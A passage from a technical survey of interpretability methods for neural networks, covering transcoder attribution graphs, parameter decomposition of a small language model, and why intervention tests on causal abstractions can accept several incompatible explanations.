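Sparsity rules out many dictionaries that exactness alone would allow. With the same number of active features, the fully trained SAE in the table left 15% of the variance unexplained, compared with 43% for the one with fixed random directions. A random dictionary would therefore need more active features or a larger error term to make the sum exact. But the artificial data show that sparsity alone isn't enough to identify the true features.

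The other argument is that graphs built from learned features have led to predictions that came true in the original model. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku was given the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it", and wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". In the graph, Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. If the model was planning the rhyme there, interfering with those features should affect the last word only at that position. They suppressed the features and activated one for "green" at each position in turn, and the last word was affected only when they did so at the line break. They found such planning features in about half of the poems they examined.

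Another explanation, of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, was only partly successful. The model has separate features for the last digits and for the rough size of the answer. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as though it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have made it add 6 to 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91. The results supported the separation between last digit and rough size, but not the more detailed account of the last digit.

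Results like these are more convincing when researchers control for how they chose the features. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) applied the same method to FLUX.1, an image generator. The attributions again add up exactly by construction, so the researchers tested them by changing features during generation. In ten experiments, people compared images with and without an intervention, without knowing which was which. In one comparison, the researchers tried to overcome the model's preference for a particular colour. With the same total amount of intervention, changing features chosen from the graph worked more often than changing the target feature alone. It also destroyed the object less often than changing features chosen because they tended to be active together. This suggests that the connections in the graph provide useful information beyond a list of active features.

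Such interventions could work even if many individual features are not reproducible. Anthropic's researchers usually change a group of related features together, and a group may cover most of a stable subspace however the dictionary divides it. Korznikov and colleagues have not tried their baselines on transcoders. One could train a transcoder whose directions stay close to random, use it to draw the Dallas graph, and swap its features for Texas and California. If the model still answered "Sacramento", the swap would remain good evidence that the model represents the state, but would no longer favour the fully learned dictionary over the partly random one.

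## Splitting the weights into components that add up to the model

A transcoder's features may not correspond to anything in the MLP it imitates. Parameter decomposition instead splits the model's own weights into parts. The parts add up to the original weight matrices, and adding up any subset of them gives weights that the same architecture can run. An exact sum is as easy to get here as in the other cases, and most of the research has gone into ruling out sums unrelated to how the model works.

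### Rank-one pieces

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the approach in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), reasoning that a network doesn't use all of its mechanisms on every input. If some combination of weights stores the fact that the sky is blue, removing that combination should change the output only on inputs that require that fact.

Later versions build each weight matrix W from matrices of rank one, the simplest kind:

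W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + uₙvₙᵀ + Δ

Each piece takes the component of the activation along v and outputs a multiple of u, like the terms of Golden's matrices. Δ is whatever the pieces leave out, so including it makes the sum exact, as an SAE's error term does.

There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. But the sum doesn't determine the pieces, even when there are only two. For example, the 2×2 identity matrix is the sum of one piece that reads and writes along (1, 0) and another that does the same along (0, 1). Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives a different pair with the same sum.

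The pieces' effects on the output don't add up the way their weights do, because nonlinear functions act between one matrix and the next. A parameter decomposition therefore doesn't give each piece a share of a logit. It lists the pieces that the model needs on a given input and implies that the others could be removed. Researchers can test this prediction by removing them.

### A lookup table that adds up exactly

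Removing all the unneeded parts at once is not a sufficient test. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a report from the company Goodfire and outside collaborators, describe a worthless decomposition that passes it perfectly. For each training example x, make up a component θₓ, a set of weights that gives the original output on x when the network uses nothing else:

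f(x | θₓ) = f(x | θ)

Here θ is the original set of weights, and θₓ is a set of weights that reproduces the model's output on training example x. We label each θₓ as needed on x and on no other input. We then add a final component, equal to θ minus the sum of all the others, and label it as never needed. The components now add up exactly to θ, and a single component reproduces the model's output on each training example. But we can construct every component except the final one without looking inside the model. The θₓ are a lookup table, and they won't work on new inputs.

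For example, suppose a tiny model computes 2x₁ + x₂, so its weights are (2, 1), and the training examples are (1, 0) and (1, 1). The made-up component (2, 0) gives the right output for (1, 0), and the made-up component (1.5, 1.5) does the same for (1, 1). The remainder is (2, 1) − (2, 0) − (1.5, 1.5) = (−1.5, −0.5).

| Components in use | Output on (1, 0) | Output on (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| All three (the original model) | 2 | 3 |
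| The example's own component | 2 | 3 |
| Its own and the other example's | 3.5 | 5 |
| Its own and the remainder | 0.5 | 1 |

The last two rows differ from the second only in components that the model supposedly doesn't need, yet the outputs are wrong.

Bushnaq and colleagues therefore require that the model's output stay the same when any combination of unneeded components is removed, wholly or partly. This rules out the lookup table but allows the more natural split into (2, 0) and (0, 1). On the input (1, 0), the model needs only (2, 0), and the output stays at 2 however much of (0, 1) remains. On the input (1, 1), it needs both components.

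The requirement also lets researchers combine explanations of single inputs. Suppose the components in a set S₁ reproduce the output on one input and those in S₂ reproduce it on another. Adding the components of S₂ that the first input doesn't need leaves its output unchanged, and the same is true of S₁ and the second input, so the two sets together reproduce both outputs. In principle, researchers could merge accounts of single prompts into accounts of behaviours such as closing brackets, and work towards an account of the whole model. Merging fails for the lookup table, whose two components together give 3.5 and 5 when the right answers are 2 and 3.

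### From gradient scores to random removals

The original method did not yet impose this requirement during training. Braun and colleagues wanted simple components that added up to the weights, with only a few needed for any one input. Each component had as many parameters as the whole network. For each input, the method used gradients to estimate how much every component mattered, kept the highest-scoring ones, and trained them to reproduce the network's output. A penalty pushed the components towards low rank.

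They tested the method on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew. One used 50 neurons to approximate 100 functions, each of the form x + ReLU(x). After training, they removed half of the components at a time. The output barely changed if they kept the components for the active inputs, and changed a lot if they didn't. However, some components also helped compute the function for a second input, so removing them caused errors when that input was active.

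Components this large use a lot of memory, and the results depended heavily on how many components the method kept for each input. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, switched to rank-one pieces and replaced the gradient scores with a learned causal importance g for each piece. A value of 0 means that the model can do without the piece on that input, and 1 means that it can't. During training, a random mask m multiplies each piece:

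m = g + (1 − g) × r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always keeps its full strength, while one with an importance of 0 can have any strength. One loss term penalises changes in the network's output, and another penalises high importances. Training therefore samples from the partial removals that expose the lookup table.

The two methods gave different results on the toy network with 50 neurons. The earlier one split the matrix that carries the neurons' results back to the residual stream into about 100 components, roughly one for each function. The stochastic method found a single block of 50 pieces that the network uses together. Both splits add up to nearly the same matrix, and the 2025 paper attributes the earlier result to keeping the wrong number of components. In another toy network, the stochastic method could use up to 20 pieces for a matrix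 that leaves two-number vectors unchanged, but it used only two. A transcoder could keep dividing such a matrix into ever narrower features.

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) extended the stochastic method to transformers. In the 2025 toy models, each piece's importance depended only on its own activation, which may not distinguish the two uses of "bank" in "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager". Christensen and Smith added an attention layer so that the importance could also depend on other tokens. They decomposed GPT-2 small using only two sentences, about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and Tiger Woods playing golf. Suppressing one or two directions in the first MLP made the model less likely to name one athlete's sport, with little effect on the other's.

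Decomposing a model on so little text leaves most of the pieces unneeded, and training can write a smaller circuit into them that the original model never had. Christensen and Smith tried to prevent this by replacing only some of the layers at a time. They also describe a related method from Chrisman and colleagues, which reconstructs the gradients for individual examples instead of the weights.

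### Searching for the worst removal

Testing a decomposition by removing pieces at random can miss serious faults. Suppose a model has 100 supposedly unneeded pieces, half of which raise a logit by 0.1 and half of which lower it by 0.1. Their effects cancel when all are present and nearly cancel under random masks, which leave a typical error of about 0.3. But removing only the 50 that lower the logit raises it by 5.

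Bushnaq and colleagues found this kind of problem in decompositions trained with only random masks, where removing some combinations of pieces made the reconstruction worse than random guessing. Their 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore searches for harmful combinations during training. One optimiser adjusts the masks to change the output as much as possible, while another adjusts the pieces and their importances to keep the change small.

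| Loss term | What it penalises | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output under the most harmful masks found | Make unneeded pieces removable in any combination |
| Random reconstruction | Changes in the output under random masks | Keep average errors low and stop training from stalling |
| Importance | The sum of gᵖ over all pieces and token positions, with p falling from 2 to 0.4 during training | Use few pieces on each input |
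| Frequency | Pieces that the model needs very often | Keep each piece simple |
| Remainder | The squared size of Δ | Make the pieces alone add up to nearly all of the weights |

Δ always has an importance of zero, so the masks can remove it too. Otherwise, Δ could contain the entire model and the pieces could be empty.

The frequency term is necessary because a rank-one piece can still do two unrelated jobs. If pieces A and B write to the same direction u, their sum also has rank one:

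u v_Aᵀ + u v_Bᵀ = u (v_A + v_B)ᵀ

Suppose the model needs piece A on 250 tokens and piece B on 250 others. The importance term is 500 whether the pieces are separate or combined, so it favours neither. Ignoring a constant factor, the frequency term adds n log₂(1 + n) for each piece, where n is the number of tokens on which the model needs that piece. The total is about 4,484 for the combined piece and 3,986 for the separate ones, so training favours separating them.

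The values of g come from another network, the causal importance function. For the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, this function is an eight-layer transformer. It takes the model's activations from every layer and position, including later positions that the model itself can't access, and outputs an importance for every piece at every position. Its dimensions imply roughly 540 million weights, about eight times as many as the model has. Anyone who wants to know which pieces matter on a new input has to run this network, but none of the five loss terms measures its size.

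### A language model in 10,000 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer, 67-million-parameter transformer they had trained on the Pile, a large text collection. They split its 24 weight matrices, excluding the embedding and unembedding, into 38,912 pieces. At the end of training, the model still needed about 10,000 of these pieces at least occasionally, and it needed 205 at an average token position.

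They then measured how well the model predicts text when it uses only some of the pieces. The last column of the table shows how far into training the original model was when it reached the same loss.

| Weights in use | Loss | Equivalent point in the original's training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed pieces, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
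| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Every piece multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Even without Δ, the pieces come close to reproducing the model, but keeping only the needed ones hurts performance more than the small differences in loss might suggest. At a loss of 3.02, the typical probability of the correct token is about a quarter lower than in the original. Bushnaq and colleagues note that they could easily have improved the scores in the last three rows by training for them directly. That improvement would not have been evidence of a better decomposition, just as the lookup table's perfect score is not evidence that the table is a good one.

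The results for adversarial removal are much worse. Bushnaq and colleagues measured KL divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities and grows the more they differ. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful masks, 3.84 after 80 steps, and 40.2 after 320. A model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would score at most 10.8. So some ways of removing supposedly unneeded pieces ruin the predictions, and the decomposition does not meet the requirement as originally stated.

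Even a good decomposition may be unable to meet this standard. In the example with 100 pieces, the small changes to the logit might be noise from circuits that the model isn't using on that input. We would expect such noise in a model with superposition, and a search that can pick out all the positive changes will always find a large error. For this reason, the search must use the same masks for every text in a batch during the evaluation. It can then exploit faults that affect many texts, but is less able to exploit noise specific to one.

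Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a decomposition should be robust to the removals people might actually want to make, such as deleting components that the model needs only for biology. This standard is reasonable, but they don't say how many search steps it corresponds to. They are also unsure whether the current decomposition is robust enough for explanations of single prompts to combine into an explanation of the whole model.

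### Compared with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also trained transcoders on the same model and replaced all four MLPs at once. For a given number of active parts, VPD increased the loss less than the transcoders did. This comparison was biased towards VPD, because it is trained to preserve the model's final output, whereas transcoders are normally trained to match each MLP's output. When the researchers trained transcoders on the final output too, VPD's advantage disappeared.

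But these transcoders worked well only under the conditions they were trained in. Each can receive either activations from the original model ("clean" inputs) or activations that already include errors from earlier transcoders. The table shows the increase in loss for VPD and for transcoders that each write to a single layer.

| Method | Clean inputs | Inputs with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
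| Transcoders trained on inputs with errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The transcoders in the second row had partly learned to correct each other's mistakes rather than imitate the MLPs. VPD was less accurate than the best transcoders under their own conditions, but its errors hardly changed with the conditions. This consistency is better evidence that its pieces correspond to something in the model.

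VPD also used about the same number of pieces however many were available. When the researchers varied the number available from half to four times the usual number, between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces were active at least once per million tokens. The transcoders used nearly every available feature, and many features in the larger dictionaries were narrower versions of features in the smaller ones.

The number of components can be stable even when the components vary between runs. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated VPD with different random seeds, the read and write vectors had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with their closest matches in another run, compared with 0.81 for ordinary single-layer transcoders and 0.13 for VPD before training. They suspect that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, and they care more about faithfulness than about finding the same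 components in every run.

### Attention behaviours that span several heads

The query and key matrices of an attention layer cover all of its heads, so a single piece can too. For a given head, the score that determines how strongly one position attends to another is an exact sum over pairs of query and key pieces:

score = sum of (v_q·x) × (u_q·u_k) × (v_k·y)

Here x and y are the activations at the two positions, and q and k label the query and key pieces. The vectors u_q and u_k are the parts of those pieces that belong to that head. The full formula also rotates these vectors by an amount that depends on the distance between the positions.

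In the second layer, one query piece and one key piece are active on nearly every token, and their combined effect is strongest at short distances. They contribute most to the head that mainly attends to the previous token, but they also affect other heads. Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query piece had no distinguishable effect. A split by head would show several heads with similar behaviour, whereas VPD attributes that behaviour to one pair of pieces.

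The same query piece also interacts with a key piece that responds to punctuation and line breaks, and together they make several heads attend to earlier boundaries in the text. A more specialised query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and interacts with a key piece that responds to "it". This pair, concentrated in two heads, sometimes connects a verb to an "it" in an unrelated earlier sentence, so the pieces describe a rather crude detector for phrases like "it is".

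### Six pieces or 150

Even 205 pieces per position are too many to read, so Bushnaq and colleagues searched for smaller sets that could explain particular predictions. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. In one search, they looked for a set that could produce "her" on its own, and found one with six pieces. In another, they also required the prediction to hold under random and adversarial changes to the remaining pieces, and the set they found had 150.

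| Treatment of the other pieces | Probability of "her" with 6 pieces | Probability of "her" with 150 pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Random strengths | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Adversarial strengths | Below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six pieces form an appealing but incomplete explanation. Four carry information about gender from "princess" to "lost", and the other two detect a verb and make a pronoun likely. All six together also produce "her" after "The lady lost". The gender route matters in the full model, where removing one of its pieces changes the top prediction to "his". But the six pieces give "her" a much higher probability than the model does, because they leave out the parts of the network that favour other words. Drori's weight-sparse circuits similarly performed well on their own without matching what the full model does.

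A second example shows how this can lead to a wrong forecast. After "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues removed the second layer's attention output pieces that appeared at the last position in their graph for this prediction. In the full model, the probability fell to 0.015. When they ran only the pieces in the graph, it stayed at almost exactly 1 after the same removal. With adversarial masks on the other pieces, it fell to 0.021, much closer to the full model's result, although the masks themselves may have caused some of the fall.

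### Editing a piece by hand

If a piece reads one thing and writes another, changing what it writes should change the model's behaviour in a predictable way. Bushnaq and colleagues found a piece in the third layer's MLP that is active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)". They kept its read vector and replaced its write vector with one that promotes the letter "o", so that the model would turn emoticons into surprised faces. The edit worked without further training.

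Bushnaq and colleagues compared the edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small change to a weight matrix. A LoRA trained on ten examples caused fewer unwanted changes than the edit in the text around emoticons, but more in other text. With 947 examples, LoRA did better on both. They acknowledge that they picked a favourable case, because the model had several pieces that seemed to deal only with emoticons. The edit is still useful evidence about this piece, since it tests what happens when the piece does something new as well as when it is absent. The edit may be most practical when there are few examples to train on.

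### From short lists of weights to an account of the computation

The criteria behind parameter decomposition come from the minimum description length principle, which prefers the shortest description that accounts for the data. In this case the description lists the pieces that the model needs on an input. Bushnaq and colleagues also use the principle to group pieces from different matrices into larger components, by minimising

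cost = sum over groups of s × (log₂ k + α × r)

where k is the number of groups, s is how often the model needs a group, and r is the group's total rank. The logarithm is the cost of naming one group out of k, and α sets how much it costs to describe the group's contents. Merging two pieces that the model always needs together saves a name each time and adds nothing to the cost of the contents. Merging two that it seldom needs together is wasteful, because the description then includes both whenever the model needs either. Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used these groups, since most pieces were interpretable individually.

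A short list of weights can still take part in a complicated computation. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no principled, general measure of how simple a piece's computation is. Rank and frequency are substitutes for such a measure, but the example of two jobs combined in one piece shows that rank alone can fail.

Their attribution graphs have a related limitation. The strength of a connection between two pieces is

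connection = slope × activation of the earlier piece × its importance

where the slope measures how a small change in the earlier piece directly affects the later one. This is a number for a single prompt and not a rule for computing one piece's activation from another's, so nobody can calculate the model's output from the graph alone. Like other estimates based on slopes, it can also be wrong about large changes. If a head already puts nearly all of its attention on one token, the slope is close to zero, but removing a piece altogether might redirect the attention.

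Many of the missing rules involve neurons, where several pieces can combine nonlinearly and produce joint effects like those in the subset expansion. If thousands of pieces combined this way, a list of the pieces would explain little.

Bushnaq and colleagues made a preliminary estimate of how often this happens. For each pair of pieces in an MLP's first matrix, they multiplied a measure of how much the pieces connect to the same neurons by a measure of how much they are both needed, with large activations, on the same tokens. They scaled the result so that each piece scored 1 with itself. In the first layer, most pairs scored far below 1. Many of the high scores were between pieces in the same group, or involved a few pieces that overlapped with almost all the others. The second layer had many more high scores, which they take as a possible sign that their decomposition of that layer is faulty.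 They call the measure crude, and it doesn't show whether any of these interactions affect the model's output.

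## When several incompatible explanations pass the same intervention tests

A list of the weights a model needs doesn't show what the model computes with them. To find out, a researcher can propose an algorithm, such as "find the repeated name, then copy the other one", and test by intervention whether the network carries it out. This is a much harder test than checking that the parts of a decomposition add up to the right output. But if the researcher has enough freedom in choosing which activations stand for which step, an algorithm can pass perfectly on a network that does something else.

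### Swapping one step between two inputs

Causal abstraction is the theory behind these tests. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm and changing the matching part of the network always lead to the same output. The researcher matches the two with an alignment map, which converts a layer's activations into new coordinates and assigns some of those coordinates to each variable. The map must be invertible so that the researcher can change the coordinates and convert them back into activations.

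Suppose a network receives two pairs of vectors and outputs "true" if the vectors match in both pairs or in neither. One candidate algorithm works out whether the first pair matches, stores the answer, and compares it with the answer for the second pair. To test this, the researcher runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and copies the coordinates for "the first pair matches" from the source run into the base run. If only the first pair matches in the base, and it doesn't match in the source, the algorithm's output changes from "false" to "true", and the network's output should change too.

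This swap is an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching that can use learned coordinates. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. Distributed alignment search, a method from Geiger and colleagues, trains the map to maximize this score, typically using a rotation. But *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement under matching interventions doesn't establish where in the network each variable is.

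### Any algorithm fits any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any invertible function. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of every network that solves the task, provided that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are
- different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer
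- every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output
- the network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each variable its own and leave at least one spare in every layer

The theorem covers swaps whose values come from runs on real inputs, including runs that themselves contain swaps.

These conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues proved that randomly initialised transformers almost surely meet the second one, ignoring rounding. They also tested a small trained network on 1.28 million inputs and found that no two produced identical activations. The third condition can fail in language models with large vocabularies, but earlier work suggests it usually holds in practice.

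The proof builds the answers into the map. On ordinary runs, the map gives each input its own value in every coordinate, so any one coordinate identifies the input and therefore the value of any variable. A swap mixes coordinates from two inputs into a combination that no ordinary run produces. The inverse map can send this combination to any unused activation, and the construction uses one that the later layers turn into the output the algorithm requires.

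For example, let the base input be (a, a, b, c) and the source be (d, d, f, g), where different letters stand for different vectors. The network outputs "false" on both. Suppose the map sends the base's activation to (0.1, 0.2) and the source's to (0.3, 0.4), and the first coordinate stands for the algorithm's variable. Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's then gives (0.3, 0.2).

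| Algorithm | Value copied from the source | Output the algorithm requires | Where the inverse map sends (0.3, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store whether the first pair matches | "It matches" | False | An activation that leads to "false" |
| Store the first vector | d, which doesn't match a | True | An activation that leads to "true" |

The two algorithms predict opposite results when the same variable is swapped, yet both pass the intervention tests on the same network, each with a different map. The network contributes little more than the ability to output both answers. Each map is a lookup table, much like the made-up weight components that reproduced a model on its training examples.

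### Perfect scores on untrained networks

The theorem proves that a suitable map exists, but training might never find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing flexibility and scored them on held-out swaps. The simplest maps used the network's own neurons, the next used rotations, and the most flexible were reversible neural networks.

The most direct test used two networks, each trained to use a different algorithm for the same task, so the right answer was known in advance. The task was to compute (P and Q) or (Q and R), where each letter stands for whether a particular pair of vectors matches. The first network's algorithm stores "P and Q" and "Q and R", and the second's stores "Q" and "P or R". With neurons or rotations as maps, the right algorithm scored perfectly in the layer that stored its variables, while the wrong one scored about 0.75 in the first network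 and 0.65 in the second. With reversible networks as maps, the wrong algorithm scored almost as well as the right one in the first network, and both scored perfectly in the second.

They also tested Pythia language models on a version of the "Mary and John" task. The algorithm stores the order in which the names appear. In "Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the order is ABBA and the answer is "Juana". Copying the order ABAB from another prompt should change the answer to "Kristi". The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but with an eight-layer reversible map, its score on the intervention test was nearly perfect at every stage, including before training. Two smaller models that never learned the task also scored perfectly on the intervention test before training.

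The untrained models don't meet the theorem's condition that the network solves the task. They can probably score well anyway because the score is based on runs with a swap, where the map determines what the later layers receive. A model that answers ordinary prompts at random can still give the right output if the map supplies the right activation.

Flexible maps did not always succeed. In the network that compares pairs of vectors, the algorithm that stores the first vector scored around 50% with every kind of map. A reversible map could fit over 99% of 1,000 training examples, but no more than about 55% of the full training set of 1.28 million. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the map was too small to represent a function as complicated as the one in the proof, so the low score may not rule out that the network uses this algorithm.

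### 45,543 readings of one XOR network

Many explanations can pass the same intervention tests even without a flexible map. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute the XOR of two inputs. The network was small enough for them to examine every circuit.

They first looked for circuits that still computed XOR perfectly after they deleted everything else, and found 85. They then listed the ways to label each circuit's neurons as logic gates consistent with the neurons' activations, and found 535.8 labellings per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total. A neuron can have more than one label because its activation can take more than two values. For example, a neuron that outputs 0, 1 or 2 according to how many of its two inputs are on acts as OR if we count any output above 0.5 as "on",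 and as AND if we count only outputs above 1.5.

This total overstates how many explanations interventions fail to rule out. The circuits only had to reproduce the network's outputs with the rest of the network removed, and the labels allowed each neuron only two states, on or off. In a second search, Méloux and colleagues started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that could represent the algorithms' variables. They accepted only matches with perfect scores on interchange interventions. After removing matches already covered by a broader one, they had 159 left, including some for each algorithm. This search used the network's own neurons and no learned map.

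In networks trained on various logic gates, increasing the width from two neurons per layer to five raised the median number of labelled circuits from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches between algorithms and neurons from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one such match. Training a network on several gates at once reduced these counts, at least up to four gates, perhaps because it left less spare capacity.

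Large models may have fewer competing explanations than these small ones on some inputs. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes tests of every subset of selected neuron groups in pretrained language models. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

### Activating a dormant pathway

An example with two coordinates shows how patching can activate a dormant pathway, as in the 2023 result by Makelov and colleagues mentioned earlier. Suppose the first coordinate is 1 in sentences about women and −1 in sentences about men, and later layers ignore it. The second is 0 in every sentence, but later layers would add any nonzero value to a logit. A researcher copies only the component along the direction (0.71, 0.71) from one sentence to another.

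| Run | Activation | Effect on the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Base sentence | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Source sentence | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Base with the source's component along (0.71, 0.71) | (0, −1) | −1 |
| Base with both coordinates from the source | (−1, 0) | 0 |

The direction patched in the third row combines a coordinate that varies without affecting the logit and a constant coordinate that would affect the logit if it changed. Neither coordinate explains any ordinary output, so the row is misleading in suggesting that the model uses gender to set the logit.

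Wu and colleagues, who include developers of distributed alignment search, replied that these illusions may result from particular ways of evaluating the method rather than from a basic flaw in it. They also argued, as did Jørgensen and colleagues, that whether such a case counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causation. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu's group also argued that the resulting explanations still help people predict and control the model.

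This is a good defence of the method as a way of controlling models. Patching the direction can lower the logit in the example. But someone who concludes that the model relies on gender will expect the logit to differ between ordinary sentences about women and men. That expectation is wrong because replacing both coordinates together has no effect, as the last row of the table shows.

### Two routes to the same output

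Extra interventions can sometimes eliminate every explanation but one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. An input X is 0 or 1, two internal units, A and B, copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Each candidate explanation is a circuit containing A, B, both or neither. The explanation treats any unit outside the circuit as fixed at 0, so it predicts that intervening on that unit has no effect.

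| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A set to 1 | X = 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual output | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Forecast from A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Forecast from A alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Forecast from B alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Forecast from neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary outputs rule out only the empty circuit. Preferring the smallest circuit that works leaves a tie between A alone and B alone, which no rule that treats the two units alike can break. Setting each unit to 1 separately while X is 0 singles out the circuit with both units, because only that circuit predicts both results. These are interchange interventions, since 1 is the value each unit would have if X were 1.

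In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the kind of data available can determine it uniquely. Whether an explanation is identifiable depends on which candidate explanations the researcher considers, which interventions are available, and how the researcher scores errors. In this example, ordinary outputs don't identify the circuit, but adding an intervention on each unit does. Adding interventions can reduce the number of candidates that make no errors, but can't increase it.

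However, the researcher has to know which interventions to add. In a large network, a second route may operate only in some contexts, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do when the name movers are missing. *The Dead Salmons* treats finding a suitable family of interventions as an open problem.

The theorem also still applies after more interventions if the researcher can choose the map after seeing the results. The circuits in the table name particular units in advance, so a wrong prediction counts against them, whereas a researcher can adjust an unrestricted map to fit every swap. A stricter procedure would fix the map first and then test it on interventions that weren't used to choose it. These could include values outside the theorem's scope, such as a point halfway between the values from two inputs. There is no reason to expect the map in the proof to predict those results correctly,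 though the network might also behave strangely on values it never normally produces.

### Restricting the map to linear functions

The map is most commonly limited to rotations or other linear functions. The proof then fails, because its map has to treat each input separately. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, rotations also distinguished the right algorithm from the wrong one in networks with known algorithms, and in Pythia their scores rose roughly as the model got better at the task.

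Linear maps may also be flexible enough for language models, since *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable non-linearly. Some features need several dimensions, but a linear map can still find them. However, small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do use non-linear representations, which a linear map would miss. A test that assumes linearity also can't show that the representations are linear.

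Linearity doesn't prevent every false match, either. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes adding a neuron that carries some feature of the input but affects nothing later in the network, so the network's behavior stays exactly the same. A map can still pick a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction the model uses for grammatical number, and treat the combination as a variable. This is the same problem as the direction (0.71, 0.71), and it arises even if the map can only rotate the activations. Language models often already contain directions like the added neuron. For example, a model choosing between singular and plural verbs can have a direction that separates sentences by gender but doesn't affect the choice.

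### Charging for complexity

Researchers could penalise complicated maps instead of banning non-linear ones. The map in the proof may need a separate entry for every combination of inputs, so it would do badly under almost any such penalty. The Pythia results suggest that a map's complexity is informative. Early in training, only the larger reversible maps scored nearly perfectly, but later a map with one or two layers was enough. The variable seems to become easier to find with training, even though the eight-layer map's score hardly changes.

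It is hard to decide how much complexity a given level of accuracy justifies. Researchers who train probes, which are classifiers that read information from activations, have argued about this for years. They have proposed control tasks, explicit trade-off curves and measures of description length, but haven't agreed on one. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case. A complexity penalty also doesn't help choose between equally simple explanations, such as A alone and B alone.

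### New inputs and random networks

Another check is to test the map on new inputs, where a lookup table should fail. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, they no longer found an alignment for the untrained 410-million-parameter Pythia model. The trained model still scored perfectly with a reversible map and reasonably well with a rotation. This is the best evidence that the earlier scores for untrained models came from the map.

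The theorem doesn't conflict with this result, because it guarantees that a map exists for all possible inputs, not that anyone can learn it from examples. The result also depends on what counts as new. In the main experiment, the test sentences were new but the names in them were not, and untrained models passed. In the tests with known algorithms, the inputs were freshly drawn random vectors, yet the wrong algorithm scored as well as the right one, or nearly so. A map can therefore work on new inputs and still support an algorithm that the network doesn't use.

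Random networks provide a more direct check on whether the map is doing the work. *The Dead Salmons*, named after a brain-imaging study that found apparent responses to social emotions in a dead fish, recommends repeating the whole analysis on randomised copies of the network. If R is the number of random copies and k is how many of them score at least as high as the real network, then

p = (1 + k) / (1 + R)

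estimates how often an equally good score would arise by chance. With 20 copies, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The choice of comparison can change the conclusion. In one experiment, probes on every layer of BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews much more accurately than chance. But no layer's probe did significantly better than probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies of the model. Similar tests have led researchers to question some sparse autoencoder results.

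A comparison with random models would correctly reject the evidence from the eight-layer map in Pythia with familiar names, because they also score nearly perfectly. But it wouldn't necessarily distinguish between two algorithms in a trained network. In the task with known algorithms, untrained networks often scored above 0.8 with reversible maps, but the trained networks scored close to 1 for both algorithms, so the wrong algorithm could also beat the random baseline.

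### Reporting every explanation that passes

If the evidence fits several explanations, researchers can report all of them. In the example with two routes, someone who has seen only ordinary outputs should report that A alone, B alone, or both together would account for them. This is more accurate than choosing a circuit arbitrarily, and it shows which intervention to try next.

With unrestricted maps, however, the theorem implies that the list would include every algorithm that solves the task and fits in the network, which makes it useless. Reporting the whole list helps only after some other restriction has shortened it. Even then, it may be too long to read, as with the 45,543 labelled circuits for XOR.

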